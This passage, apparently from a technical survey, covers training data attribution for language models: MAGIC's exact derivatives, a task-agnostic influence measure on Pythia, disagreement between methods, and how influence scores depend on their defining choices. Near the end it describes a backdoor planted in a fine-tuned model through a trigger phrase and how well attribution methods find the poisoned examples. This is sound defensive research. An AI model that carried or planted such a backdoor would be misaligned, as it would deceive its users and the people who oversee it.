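Accounting for the optimizer raised the rank correlation by 75% to 102% in these runs. Most of the remaining error came from treating each step's response as linear. That error grows with the learning rate and the number of remaining steps, since each step adds to it. Documents seen early in a long pretraining run are therefore the hardest to score. This may be one reason methods such as OPUS and DAiSy can do well while looking only one step ahead. In Deng and colleagues' selection experiments, looking a few steps ahead often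 matched or beat following the effect to the end of training.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids most of these approximations. Ilyas and Engstrom split the error of any prediction about retraining into the method's mistake about the average result and random variation that no method can predict from the data. They remove the random variation by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the data, so that the same training set always gives the same model. They then compute the exact derivative of the final output with respect to each example's weight by working backwards through every step of training.

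Influence scores can be tested by dropping a random 1% of the training data, retraining the model, and comparing the predicted losses with the actual ones. In one such test on a small image classifier, a newer method's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses, against 0.25 for earlier methods. On Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on instructions, the newer method reached 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

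MAGIC is the strongest evidence that influence functions can predict retraining in a language model, and it implies that much of the earlier failure came from poor approximations of the derivative. But its predictions apply only to one exact training run and to small removals. Because it extrapolates linearly, its accuracy should fall as more of the data is removed. It also requires a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data. Many standard procedures do not, although a developer can often modify them. Averaging MAGIC's results over many seeds would extend them to new training runs, but the calculation would have to be repeated for each seed.

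### Measuring progress without a test example

All these methods need a test example or a target set. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, drop this requirement. They score a batch of training data by how much closer it brings the parameters to those of the finished model:

‖θ* − θₜ‖² − ‖θ* − θₜ₊₁‖²

Here θ* is the final parameters, and θₜ and θₜ₊₁ are the parameters before and after the step. If a model's only parameter starts at 0 and ends at 10, a step from 0 to 1 scores 100 − 81 = 19, and a step from 0 to −1 scores 100 − 121 = −21.

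They applied the measure to 18 pretraining runs of the open Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters and 154 saved checkpoints each. Literary text moved the models towards their final parameters more strongly early in training, and science and computing text did so later. This pattern was broadly the same across model sizes and random seeds. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the share of examples that pushed it away from its final state rose from about 1% or less in the first half of training to 8% to 10% near the end.

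A high score means that an example agreed with the direction the run eventually took, not that it made the model better. The rankings changed considerably when Nishida and colleagues replaced the final model with a much earlier checkpoint. They also computed TracIn-style scores against held-out text from particular subjects, which did not consistently show the shift from literature to science. Their measure assumes plain gradient descent and treats the parameters between two checkpoints as fixed. For the smallest model, the rank correlation between this approximation and the exact score was 0.59 early in training and 0.95 late.

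### Estimator, counterfactual or question

Attribution methods often disagree when given the same model and data. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters. The methods used gradients, the model's hidden states, separate embedding models, or shared words. Rank correlations between methods from different families were low or close to zero.

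They also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. The predictions were consistently more than 75% accurate only within a family of methods, and random guessing would be right half the time. Even that figure somewhat overstates the agreement, because the test fits a separate weight for each query and the weight can be negative. A method that ranks the documents in exactly the reverse order would therefore get a perfect score.

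*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from largely the same team that reported the failures on Llama 2, argues that every influence score depends on three choices: the behaviour to explain, the change to the training data, and the process that turns the changed data into a new model. Two methods that make different choices can both be exact and still rank the training examples differently.

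They showed this with a simple classifier of clothing images, for which they could compute the answers almost exactly. The ranking of training examples changed depending on whether they removed an example or gave it more weight, and on whether they measured the model's score for the correct class or its loss. The ranking from a single gradient step was almost uncorrelated with the ranking from the inverse Hessian, which describes training the model to a new optimum. When they held these three choices fixed, approximation errors grew with larger changes to the model.

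In language models, it also matters which behaviour the influence scores are computed for. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on science questions after giving some training examples wrong answers and others mismatched explanations. Scoring examples by their influence on the answer token worked best for finding the wrong answers, with an average precision of 0.64 to 0.94 depending on the method, compared with 0.11 to 0.13 for influence on the loss over the explanation. The explanation loss was better for finding mismatched explanations. With gradient similarity, it gave an average precision of 0.60, compared with 0.24 for the margin between the correct answer and its closest alternative.

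Another test used a planted backdoor, a trigger phrase that made the model give a wrong answer only in certain contexts. Other training examples contained the same phrase with correct answers. TracIn had an average precision of 0.87 when it measured influence on the answer token and 0.48 when it used the loss over the whole response. Hidden-state similarity scored 0.49 and chose harmless examples with the trigger phrase twice as often as random selection did, because those examples resemble the harmful ones.

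The estimator still made a large difference. With the same answer token as the behaviour to explain, gradient similarity reached only 0.22, TRAK 0.19 and LESS 0.18. Changing the behaviour to explain was not enough to make these methods accurate here, and switching to AdamW's formula improved the trajectory methods even though the behaviour stayed the same.

The failures in this section therefore have different causes. MAGIC's accuracy and the gains from AdamW's formula suggest that some come from the estimators. The damped formula differs from retraining because it describes a different counterfactual, so a better approximation of the formula would not close the gap. Fact-tracing tests often measure whether a method finds the documents that teach a fact, rather than whether it predicts the effect of removing them. If 50 documents teach the same fact, removing any one changes almost nothing,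 so a method that correctly reported this would fail a test that requires finding all 50.

Retraining on the changed data can show whether a score is useful even when its exact meaning is unclear. For the backdoor, Li and colleagues removed the 10% of training examples that TracIn ranked highest for the answer token and fine-tuned the model again. The trigger's success rate fell from 81% of prompts to about 5%, with little change in accuracy on clean questions.
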